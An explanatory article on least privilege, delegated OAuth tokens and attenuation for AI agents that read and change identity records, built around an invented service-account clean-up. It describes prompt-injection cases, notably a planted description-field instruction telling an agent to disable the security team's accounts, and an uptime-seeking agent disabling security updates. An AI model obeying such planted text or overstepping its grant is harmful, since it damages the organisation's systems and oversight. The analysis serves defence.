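# Least-privilege and delegated access for AI agents that use identity and credential data

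## Background: identity data, least privilege and standing access

Identity systems record which people and programs may use an organisation's computers and what each may do there. AI agents, which use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out through other software, have begun to read these records and sometimes change them. Least-privilege access limits an agent to the access its task needs, and delegated access lets it act on the authority of a person who remains answerable for the work.

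Most of the accounts in a large identity system belong to software. A non-human identity is an account that a program uses, such as a service account for a nightly job or an account for a cloud workload or an AI agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million such accounts at companies, where they outnumbered human accounts by 144 to 1. Identra's *What is the OWASP Non-Human Identity Top 10?* quotes a survey by the security company CyberArk that put the ratio at 82 to 1. The samples differ, but at either ratio a security team has too many accounts to know each one individually.

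### What the record of one account holds

Take an invented company. An administrator asks an AI agent to find service accounts whose owner has left and to disable the unused ones. One of the accounts it finds is svc-billing-export. The company's identity data on it, meaning the records of its owner, privileges, lifecycle state and credentials, look like this:

| Kind of identity data | Record of svc-billing-export | What a reader can infer |
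|---|---|---|
| Owner | An employee who left in March 2026 | Probably nobody is watching the account |
| Privileges | Can write to the customer database | Whoever controls the account can alter customer records |
| Lifecycle state | Still enabled, apparently unused | The account works although nobody seems to need it |
| Credentials | One key, dating from 2023, last used 212 days ago | Copies of the key may sit in old scripts and files |

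A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, certificate or token. The record normally includes the key's identifier and dates but not its secret part, so reading the record does not let anyone log in as svc-billing-export.

Real systems keep much the same information. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use the Microsoft Graph to Report Service Principal Sign-In Activity* (2024) explains that every application in Microsoft's Entra ID needs a "service principal", an object that defines who can use the application and what the application can reach. Programs can read and change these objects' properties, permissions and role assignments through Microsoft's Graph interface. The records have gaps. *Understand Why a Service Principal Was Created in Your Entra Tenant* (2026), a post by the Microsoft employee milgo, says that finding out why a service principal existed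 used to mean matching audit logs against Graph queries or starting a long investigation. The post announces new log entries that help answer the question.

### Why agents get this data, and why it is sensitive

Much of the work on identity data is cross-checking that takes patience, and people are glad to hand it to a machine. For an access review, someone gathers evidence so that managers can confirm that each account still needs its access. Clean-up means finding accounts that remain after the person or job they were created for is gone. Identra notes that the OWASP Foundation, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranked failure to remove them, or "improper offboarding", first in its 2025 list for non-human identities. During an incident, responders want to know quickly what a stolen account could have accessed.

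An agent can do a good part of this with read-only access, but that access can still be dangerous. Sorting the records by privilege and then by date of last use produces a list of the best accounts to steal, which are the powerful ones that nobody owns or looks at. There are many candidates, since non-human identities are "often overprivileged", according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Permission data is useful enough to attackers that a well-known tool, BloodHound, does little but map it. The Stack describes BloodHound as an application for charting permissions and attack paths in Active Directory, Microsoft's older identity system.

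On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an attack that had begun with one neglected account. A Russian state-sponsored group, which Microsoft (2024) calls Midnight Blizzard, tried passwords against a limited set of accounts until it got into an old test environment that lacked multi-factor authentication. From there it found and took over an old test application that still had privileged access to the company's corporate systems, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack*. iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* reports that the group used that application to create others and gave them a role that gives access to mailboxes. The intruders had to find the forgotten application themselves, but anyone who could steer an agent with read access to every record could ask the agent to find it.

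### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether the request is allowed. People confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns against this because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. Even after the invented company's identity system has authenticated the caller as the clean-up agent, it must still check whether that agent is allowed to disable svc-billing-export.

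An agent's access ought to depend on who sent it. Delegation gives an agent part of a person's authority and records both the person and the agent, for instance with an on-behalf-of token naming both. Under impersonation, the agent uses the person's own credentials, so the system identifies only the person. If an administrator lends the agent her password and it disables the wrong account, the log will show that she did it.

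Practice lags behind the theory. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit human credentials.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage that an accident or error can cause. Least privilege also leaves auditors fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

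Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime and make that result wrong.

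Designers still take the shortcut of giving an agent broad access once instead of checking each request. Six national cyber agencies from five countries warn about this in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets gets broad access at start-up and then relies on stored access decisions. An attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component can use the agent to call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

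Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the administrator's request does not list the accounts the agent will have to open, and nobody can write that list until the agent has done some of the work. The convenient alternative is standing access, which an account keeps even when nobody is using it. Surapani and colleagues consider standing access a poor match for agents because an agent does not know in advance which tool or object a task will require, so the organisation grants too much access.

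svc-billing-export has standing access to the customer database, and has kept it through 212 idle days. Give the clean-up agent a permanent account that can read every record and disable any account, and the company has built a stronger version of the thing it set out to remove. The alternative is just-in-time access, which the system grants when a task needs it and withdraws automatically afterwards.

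### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program with few privileges can still use one of them on behalf of the wrong person. Most operating systems use ambient authority, which means that when a program names an object and an operation, the system checks whether the program's account has the right, regardless of whose request the program is serving. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this problem with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

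Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in the SYSX directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

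According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the company, and had no way to keep them apart. The compiler was a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds authority and misuses it at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority.

The obvious fixes do not work well. Customers had legitimate reasons to have the compiler write into other directories, so it could not simply refuse to do so. Blocking only the name (SYSX)BILL would have left SYSX's other sensitive files unprotected, along with any added later. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy wanted to use capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer with no right to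 the billing file has no capability to give the compiler, so the compiler cannot write there on that customer's behalf. Most mainstream systems have not adopted this solution.

AI agents have the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical patching agent with broad write access to the files on company devices. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

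### When the deputy is a language model

A programmer could, with effort, find every place where Hardy's compiler wrote a file and decide whose authority should apply there. But an AI agent chooses its tools as it runs and uses the output of one step to choose the next, so nobody can inspect a full list of its actions beforehand.

An attacker can also redirect an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Many identity records have a free-text description field that an attacker could use in the same way. Anyone who can edit the description of svc-billing-export could write that the account is exempt from review, and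 that the agent should disable the security team's accounts instead.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct a comparison he kept hearing from colleagues between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field that should hold only data. Programmers can prevent this by passing the data separately, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give the developers' instructions priority or by marking off untrusted text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that these measures will ever stop attacks completely.

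An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require restarts.

The limits on an agent must therefore hold even if the model is fully misled. David C assesses the risk by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. Under that assumption, protection has to come from ordinary software outside the model, whose rules persuasive text cannot change. Surapani and colleagues reach the same conclusion about authorization, where they treat the model's output as an input to the decision and never as the decision itself.

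In the clean-up task, limiting the agent's access greatly reduces the damage it can do if it is misled. An agent that can read every record and disable any account can reveal the company's weak points and shut down its systems. If it can read only the records of accounts without an owner, and disable only those that a person has approved, the worst case is a leak about those accounts, plus any mistakes the person approves. The agent can still misjudge an account. One that has been idle for 212 days may no longer be needed, or it may run an export once a year.

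There is less agreement on how far to take the standard. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent reading a description that a junior developer can edit could do no more than the junior developer, and the clean-up would probably stall. The six agencies are more cautious. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, rules out the clean-up. Organisations that go ahead are relying on narrow, temporary and supervised access to reduce the risk enough.

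### Where the check goes

An agent acts on other systems through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as one to disable a named account, and software outside the model carries it out and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that agents use to find and call tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

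If tool calls are the agent's only route to the identity system, they are also the natural place for complete mediation. A policy decision point decides whether a request is allowable, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out that decision. When the agent tries to disable svc-billing-export, the enforcement point holds the call until the decision comes back. It blocks a forbidden call whether the model made it because of sound reasoning or because of a sentence somebody planted in a description field.

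## How AI agents query identity systems, and how accurate their answers are

Microsoft's MCP Server for Enterprise checks permissions when AI agents query a company's records in Entra ID. A user asks an agent a question in ordinary language, the agent's model turns it into a request to the Microsoft Graph API, and the server refuses any request the user isn't authorized to make. This prevents unauthorized access to records, but an authorized agent can still misread them. If it disables accounts because of that mistake, it can stop a working system.

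### From a question to a directory query

The server gives an agent three tools. `microsoft_graph_suggest_queries` finds example queries that resemble the question, `microsoft_graph_list_properties` lists the fields that a type of record contains, and `microsoft_graph_get` runs a query. Microsoft explains the process with a simple question, how many users the company has:

1. The model works out from the prompt that it needs a count of users, and calls the suggestion tool.
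2. The tool converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with a catalogue of example queries. It returns the closest matches, such as a query that counts all users and another that counts only guests.
3. The model chooses a match, here `GET /users/$count`, and fills in any details the query needs.
4. The model passes the query to `microsoft_graph_get`, and the server checks whether the user and her software may run it.
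5. The server sends the query to Graph and returns the result as structured data.
6. The model puts the result into a sentence: the directory has 10,930 users.

Most of the possible errors occur in the third step. For example, if the model picks the query that counts guests, the request still passes the permission check, Graph returns a correct count of guests, and the administrator mistakes it for the number of users. The agent also shows her the query it ran, but she can catch the mistake only if she knows how to read the query.

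The catalogue holds more than 500 examples, and an early test suggests that agents did well when a question was close to one of them. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *Testing the MCP Server for Enterprise* (2025), an experienced Graph user got good answers when he asked how many security groups his organisation had and how many SharePoint sites were connected to Teams. He then asked which people with an expensive E5 licence were not making full use of it. The agent proposed a sensible method, measuring each person's activity over 30 days, but the script it wrote did not work. It used a command from a version of Microsoft's toolkit that had been out of date since July 2023, and its search for E5 licences could not succeed because Microsoft uses many different codes for them. He concluded that the preview was not ready for serious work. This was one person's trial a year ago. The script came from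 the model, which a company can replace without changing the server, and a current model would probably write a better one.

The clean-up task needs several queries. For svc-billing-export, the agent has to find the account's owner, check whether that person has left, look up when the account last signed in, and then combine the results itself. Microsoft publishes sample prompts for similar questions, including who owns an application and which users have not signed in for 30 days.

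### Two conditions for every request

For the check in the fourth step, Microsoft requires the signed-in person to hold a role that allows the query and the client, meaning the program in which the agent runs, to hold a matching scope. A scope is the set of operations and resources that a grant covers. Because both are required, giving a client more scopes never lets a user see more than her role allows. An administrator who can read everything in Entra's own console can read only part of it through a client with few scopes.

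Microsoft's setup guide lists 36 scopes, all read-only. Three probably cover the clean-up: `MCP.Application.Read.All` for the service accounts and their owners, `MCP.User.Read.All` for the people, and `MCP.AuditLog.Read.All` for sign-ins. If an administrator runs the grant command without listing scopes, Microsoft's software grants all of them. Running the command again with a shorter list leaves the extra scopes in place, because the command only adds to what the client already has. She has to revoke the unwanted scopes separately.

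The administrator cannot disable svc-billing-export through this server, whatever her role, because the server cannot create, change or delete anything, approve a request or reset a password. *Howto Analyze Provisioning Logs* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August 2026 Microsoft still described the server as a read-only preview, available only in its global public cloud. Microsoft plans to add write operations in a later release. Until then, the agent can prepare the list of accounts, but someone has to disable them another way.

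The server also accepts no more than 100 calls a minute from each user. An agent that looked up 1,000 service accounts one at a time would need at least ten minutes. But a single query can return many accounts, so the cap rarely delays ordinary work and would do little to slow someone copying the directory.

The server returns data to the client, which may be another company's product, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Microsoft's activity logs record each request, but the server does not log the contents. Microsoft tells customers to check how their client stores prompts and returned data. The scopes determine which kinds of record the agent may request, but masking individual fields within a record requires a separate control.

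### When nobody is at the keyboard

The server works only with delegated permissions, so every request needs a signed-in person. This suits an administrator who asks questions and reads the answers. Her role limits what the agent can see, the log records her user ID, and if she loses the role, the agent loses the access that came with it.

It does not suit an unattended nightly clean-up, because it requires a signed-in user and Microsoft does not support requests that a program makes in its own name. Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, also require a signed-in user with suitable roles.

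Builders who want unattended agents therefore use application permissions, which belong to the program itself. Pkg Stats' *ms-365-admin-mcp-server* describes a community-built MCP server that uses them for administrative work in Microsoft 365. The agent can then run at any hour, but no person's role narrows the request, so the program can use everything in its grant every time it runs. A builder can also create an ordinary user account and have the software sign in as that user. This technically meets the requirement for a signed-in user, but the log then names a person who does not exist. Either way, the company has another non-human identity with standing access.

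Microsoft has tried to limit the damage that agents with their own Entra identities can do. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, Graph does not let these agents receive certain powerful permissions, including `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `Application.ReadWrite.All`, and any design in which an agent manages other applications will fail. Many service accounts in Entra are applications, so these agents cannot do much of the clean-up. A builder can get around the block by using an ordinary application account instead.

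### Servers that can also change accounts

Okta, which sells identity systems, instead released an open-source MCP server in September 2025 that can change accounts as well as read them. Okta (2025) suggested that administrators could ask for a report of users inactive for 90 days, or tell the agent to "Deactivate all users who tried to log in within the last 30 minutes." The second prompt combines finding a group of users and locking them out in a single request. Okta has since added a hosted server in Early Access, which means customers can try it before general availability.

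| Server | Examples of what an agent can read | Examples of what an agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's MCP Server for Enterprise | Users, applications, roles, devices and logs, all through `microsoft_graph_get` | Nothing |
| Okta's open-source server | Users (`list_users`), applications (`list_applications`), logs (`get_logs`) | Deactivate a user (`deactivate_user`), delete an application (`delete_application`) |
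| Okta's hosted server | Logs (`query_syslog`), users (`manage_user`) | Create, update, deactivate or delete users (also `manage_user`) |

The open-source server has separate tools for reading and writing, and scopes determine which of them the model can see. According to Okta, at start-up the server removes every tool whose scope is missing from its settings. It checks the scope again when the model calls a tool, in case the access token, the short-lived credential used for the call, has lost that scope in the meantime. The hosted server takes the list of scopes from the access token, as Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* explains. Its `manage_user` tool both reads and writes, so what an agent can do with it depends on the scopes, not the tool's name. These limits apply to all users, and Okta notes that even a super admin cannot change a policy through the hosted server with a read-only client.

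These scopes are coarse. An agent that only has to deactivate users needs `okta.users.manage`, which also lets it create users, edit them and delete those already deactivated. A company that wants to limit the agent to deactivating accounts on an approved list needs a finer check on each call.

The open-source server can also run without anyone signing in, once an administrator gives it a private key and an admin role. The setup steps include turning off proof of possession, a safeguard that prevents a thief from using a stolen token without the matching key. Removing it is a significant risk when the agent can deactivate users.

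### How often the answers are right

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from a company's test of its own product. In *Sola-Visibility-ISPM*, Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues (2026) put 77 questions to an agent made by their employer, Sola Security. The agent worked on live data from a real business environment that used Amazon's cloud platform AWS, Okta and Google Workspace. Like Microsoft's server, it first looked up similar examples for the model to adapt, and then it wrote database queries to answer the questions.

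The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite published security rules as questions, then asked practitioners to check the results. Some questions are close to the clean-up, such as which active access keys are more than 90 days old. Five security experts graded the agent's answers, giving 1 for fully correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for wrong. Accuracy is the average grade, while strict success counts only fully correct answers. The last three columns below show the whole numbers of answers consistent with the published rates.

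| Questions about | Number | Accuracy | Strict success | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS settings and accounts | 39 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Google Workspace | 14 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Inventory across platforms | 14 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Okta | 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 77 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 59 | 11 | 7 |

The AWS questions make up half the set and raise the overall score. All 39 can be answered with yes or no, and several concern a single setting, such as whether passwords must contain a lowercase letter. Thirteen of the 14 inventory questions ask for a list, which the clean-up also requires. The agent got only 64% of the inventory questions fully right. That figure is rough because there were only 14 questions, but it is a better guide to the clean-up than the 90% for AWS.

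The agent seldom misunderstood what people wanted. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, gave its answers 0.99 for relevance. It was weaker at adapting an example query to the data it was searching. The judges scored its adaptation at 0.32 on Google Workspace questions that it worked through step by step. Across all platforms, adaptation scores correlated with correctness scores, at about 0.5 when the agent worked in steps and about 0.8 when it adapted an example and ran it once. Partly correct answers included queries that found only some of the expected accounts, and answers that identified the right problem but left out context.

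The model judges did not agree with the experts well enough to replace them in checking the agent's answers. They scored its correctness at 0.83 on Okta, where the experts gave 0.65, and at 0.54 on Google Workspace, where the experts gave 0.75. This disagreement affects Engelberg and colleagues' conclusion that working in steps gives more correct answers than the quick method. The judges' scores support it, at 0.87 against 0.78, but the experts scored the quick method higher, at 0.86 against 0.81. The agent used the quick method when it had found a close example, so those questions may have been easier.

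The test probably overstates how well the agent would do at clean-up work. Sola chose the questions, and the practitioners reworked or removed any that the data alone could not answer. One such question is whether anyone still needs svc-billing-export, since only someone in the finance department may know. None of the 77 questions is about whether the person responsible for a service account has left the company. However, models have improved a good deal since the test, so a current agent would probably score higher.

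After finding out what an account can do, the agent may also have to decide whether the account should have that access under the company's rules. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark by Debdeep Sanyal and colleagues, tests this second step with invented organisations. Engelberg and colleagues describe it as giving a model a hierarchy of roles and a set of permission rules to interpret and apply. A model could fail at the clean-up by misapplying the rule to the right records, or by retrieving the wrong records even if it does well on OrgAccess.

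### What the errors mean when the agent disables accounts

In Sola's test, 18 of the 77 answers (23%) were not fully right, and an agent that acted on every answer immediately would have acted on those too. The clean-up depends on at least three answers, about ownership, departure and last use. If each has a 77% chance of being fully right and the errors are independent, all three are fully right 46% of the time. At the 64% rate for inventory questions, that falls to 26%. These are rough estimates, because the errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

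An agent looking for abandoned accounts can miss one, which leaves the company with a risk it already had, or it can list an account that is still in use, which may stop somebody's payroll or billing if the account is then disabled. For a clean-up, the kind of error matters more than the total, but Sola's scores do not separate the two.

Even an accurate agent can wrongly list many accounts as abandoned, because most accounts are in use. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 service accounts, of which 100 are abandoned, and the agent classifies each account correctly 95% of the time. It would list 95 of the abandoned accounts and 45 of the 900 in use, so almost a third of the 140 accounts on its list would still be in use. The 95% is an assumption, since Sola measured accuracy per answer, not per account.

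Real errors would be less evenly spread, because one faulty query can misjudge a whole class of accounts. If the agent looks only at sign-ins with a password, every account that uses a key will appear idle, including the busiest ones. Okta's *Best practices* advises administrators to check a sample by hand before they trust a sensitive result, which would usually reveal an error this large. If 45 of the 140 listed accounts are in use, a random check of ten will miss them all only about 2% of the time. If only three are in use, the same check will miss them all about 80% of the time, so sampling is likely to catch a broken query but not a few serious exceptions. Okta also warns that very large queries can return incomplete results, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

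How much harm an error does depends on how soon someone notices it and whether the change can be undone. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account in moments, while some deletions are permanent. Microsoft's newer products include safeguards for both kinds of error. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent, in public preview since its Ignite conference in November, that looks for gaps in a company's sign-in protections and recommends new policies. An administrator has to approve the policies, and they start in report-only mode, which shows their effect before the system enforces them. The same announcement covers a seven-day block on permanently deleting critical objects and a paid plan that keeps daily backups for up to 30 days.

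Even 30 days may be too short for svc-billing-export. If the account runs an export once a year and last did so 212 days ago, the next run is 153 days away. A company that disabled the account today and permanently deleted it 30 days later would discover the mistake about four months after the deletion, by which time the last backup containing the account would have expired.

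## How a person's authority is delegated to an agent

The identity system can evaluate a request to disable svc-billing-export only by the credential that comes with it. An agent working for an administrator can present her credentials, those of its own account, or a token that names both the administrator and the agent.

### What the receiving system can see

| What the agent presents | Who the identity system sees | Whose rights limit the request | What the log can show |
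|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator's credentials | Only the administrator | Hers | She disabled the account |
| Credentials of the agent's own account | Only the agent | The agent's | The agent disabled the account, for an unknown person |
| A delegated token | Both | Hers, narrowed by what she granted | The agent disabled the account on her behalf |

Builders often choose one of the first two because they are easy to set up. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) found both among official MCP servers. GitHub's server started with a personal access token, which belongs to one user, and the server for Grafana, a monitoring tool, started with a service account token. Each running copy of such a server has a single identity, so a company with 50 administrators must run 50 copies or let everyone share one identity.

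Impersonation can be narrower than lending someone a password. Under the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a program that impersonates a person is indistinguishable from her within a defined set of rights, and a token can limit those rights by scope or time. A ten-minute token that can only read service accounts is fairly safe even if it names only the administrator, but the log still doesn't show whether she or her agent took an action. For this reason, the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, wants delegation to replace impersonation (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*).

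Giving the agent its own account solves that problem but can make the agent a confused deputy, because a support worker who isn't allowed to disable accounts can ask the agent to disable one. The agent could add a note saying who asked, but the identity system couldn't verify the note. A separate account makes more sense for work that nobody in particular requested, such as a nightly report.

### A token exchange, step by step

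OAuth is a family of standards for letting software act for a user without learning her password. An authorization server issues an access token, and the service that holds the data accepts it. RFC 8693 adds a way to trade one token for another. In the clean-up, the exchange could go like this:

1. The administrator signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that represents her, called the subject token.
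2. The agent proves its own identity and receives an actor token, which represents the agent.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the authorization server. It also names the service where it will use the new token and the scope it wants.
4. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The administrator's token may include a `may_act` field naming the agent allowed to act for her, in which case the server can refuse any other.
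5. The server issues the new token, normally with its lifetime. If it granted a different scope from the one requested, it must report that too.
6. The agent attaches the new token to its request, and the identity system checks the signature, the contents and its own rules before it acts.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "admin@example.com",
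  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" },
  "aud": "https://identity.example.com",
  "scope": "accounts.read accounts.disable",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the administrator, and the actor inside `act` is the agent. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. The scope allows the agent to read and disable accounts. The token expires at 10:15 UTC on 5 December 2026, which `exp` gives in seconds since 1970. The authorization server, identified by `iss`, signs the token, so the agent cannot add a scope without invalidating the signature.

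Many tokens also carry a `client_id`, which builders sometimes use to identify the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed standard, uses `client_id` for the registered software, `sub` for the person who gives the authority, and `act.sub` for the party using that authority. The distinction matters when a company runs dozens of agents in one registered application, because they all share its `client_id`.

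If a token exchange request leaves out the actor token, the resulting token can only let the agent impersonate the administrator. Even with an actor token, the authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names both of them. A request for several scopes at several services covers every combination. For example, asking for read and disable access at the identity and billing systems requests four permissions, when the task may need only two. The administrator's original token also remains valid after the exchange. If it grants broader access than the new token, the builder should keep it where the model cannot use it.

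### Working out what the agent may do

The authority the agent ends up with should be the overlap of three sets:

**effective authority = the person's rights ∩ the agent's grant ∩ the resource's policy**

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a grant as part of a user's authority that she delegates under stated conditions, within limits set by the organisation's policy. RFC 8693, the OAuth token exchange standard, provides a way to convey the resulting permissions but does not define how to calculate them, so each company has to build that rule into its own systems.

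Suppose the administrator can manage every service account but has no access to customer data. She grants the agent permission to read and disable service accounts whose owner has left. The identity system also requires a second person to approve before an agent disables anything that can write to a production database.

| Action | Administrator's rights | Agent's grant | Resource's policy | Result |
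|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record of svc-billing-export | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Disable the account | Yes | Yes | After a second approval | Held |
| Delete the account | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Issue a new key for the account | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Change customer records | No | No | No | Refused |

The refusal to issue a new key matters because anyone with a working key could sign in as svc-billing-export and change customer records, which neither the administrator nor the agent may do directly. A company that works out the overlap one action at a time can miss this, so it has to treat control over an account's keys as access to everything the account can reach.

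The scope in the example token is also broader than the administrator's grant, because `accounts.disable` covers every account, including those with an owner. Either the identity system has to check ownership itself, or the token needs more detail. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows a token to include such detail, for instance a list of accounts.

A detailed token can still go out of date. If someone in finance takes over svc-billing-export at 10:05, the agent's token still covers it until 10:15. For this reason, Ibrahim and Li (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026) object to relying on fixed token contents. They treat delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks at each request. For example, a contract might let an agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the corporate network. Their method adds delegations to the company's existing map of who may access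 what, so agents don't need a separate set of rules. But each decision then depends on current data, which a service outside the company may not have.

The formula assumes the agent works for one person. An agent in a team's chat channel may take requests from an administrator who can disable accounts and a colleague who can only read them. South notes that no popular protocol supports such shared agents. A cautious builder could limit the agent to actions that every member of the channel is allowed to take, but then adding one junior colleague could prevent the agent from doing the clean-up.

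### When the agent hands work to another agent

The clean-up agent may ask a sub-agent to search the logs for signs that svc-billing-export is still in use. Under the rule of attenuation, each further delegation can narrow authority but never widen it. The sub-agent does not need to disable anything, so its token should allow only reading.

An RFC 8693 token can record this chain. Its `act` claim names the sub-agent as the current actor, and a second `act` nested inside it names the clean-up agent. But under the standard, the receiving system must ignore the earlier actors when it decides on access, because they are "informational only". *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) concludes that token exchange cannot enforce attenuation over a longer chain.

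The token cannot enforce this rule by itself, but the authorization server can, by refusing to issue a broader token at each exchange. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes this approach. The agents then have to contact the server every time they delegate, and the identity system has to rely on the server to compare the scopes correctly. This is probably acceptable within one company, but it is harder when the sub-agent belongs to a supplier with its own authorization server.

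Macaroons, a kind of capability token from 2014, let an agent narrow its own token without contacting a server. They use an HMAC, a short code that someone can compute from a text only with the right key. The identity system has a secret key, K, and calculates a code for the original grant. Each added restriction, or caveat, produces a new code, with the previous code as its key:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, grant identifier)
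- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "account = svc-billing-export")

The clean-up agent starts with s₀, adds both caveats, and gives the sub-agent the grant identifier, the caveats and s₂. To remove the second caveat, the sub-agent would need s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂. The sub-agent can add a third caveat and delegate again. When the request arrives, the identity system repeats the calculation from K and accepts the token only if the final code matches and the request satisfies every caveat.

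Every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key K, and anyone with K can create a token with no caveats. The risk is small if one identity system does all the checking but serious if many services do. Asor's design uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. The sub-agent presents the whole chain of tokens, each containing a hash of the one before it, which prevents an attacker from attaching a narrow token to a different, broader parent.

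Under Asor's rules, a child token's scope must fall within its parent's, every limit on the parent must also appear on the child and be at least as strict, and the child must not expire later. Suppose the clean-up agent's token covers the 140 accounts on its list until 10:15. The agent can pass on permission to read svc-billing-export until 10:05, but the identity system will reject a token that lasts until 10:30. The system will also reject a token that leaves out the list of accounts, because a missing limit counts as no limit.

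Attenuation does not change the parent token. The clean-up agent can still disable accounts after delegating only read access, so attenuation does not protect the company if someone hijacks that agent. To reduce the risk, Asor suggests short lifetimes, early revocation and a maximum chain length, for example five. However, the format does not limit how many sub-agents an agent may create, so a hundred sub-agents with narrow tokens could together do most of what their parent can.

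### Stolen tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, whether it came from a log file or an intercepted message. A sender-constrained token works only for its intended holder. One method, DPoP, puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. The agent then signs a small proof for each request with the matching private key, and the identity system rejects the token if the proof is missing. Okta's setup for unattended agents turns this safeguard off.

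Signing requests with a private key is only as secure as the key itself. It also does not protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is still the key's rightful holder and signs the attacker's request like any other.

Audience restriction protects against a service that steals tokens the agent sends it. If the agent sends its identity-system token to a dishonest calendar tool, the tool could try to use it on the identity system. With audience restriction, each token is meant for one service, so the calendar tool receives only a calendar token. This prevents the theft provided each service refuses tokens meant for another.

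### What the MCP specification covers

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to state which server it wants a token for, and the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. A server that calls another service on the agent's behalf needs a separate token and must not forward the one it received.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026) describes an authorization process based on OAuth 2.1. When an agent's client makes a request without a token, the server rejects it and directs the client to the authorization server. The user signs in and consents, and the client attaches the resulting token to every later request. If the agent needs a permission it lacks, the server's response lists the missing scopes, and the client can request them. An account clean-up agent could therefore start with read access and request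 `accounts.disable` only when it has a list of accounts to disable.

This approach supports least privilege better at the start of a task than at the end. The specification directs clients to include their earlier scopes in each new request to keep permissions they still need. An agent that needed `accounts.disable` once may keep requesting it for every later token, because the procedure has no step for dropping a scope.

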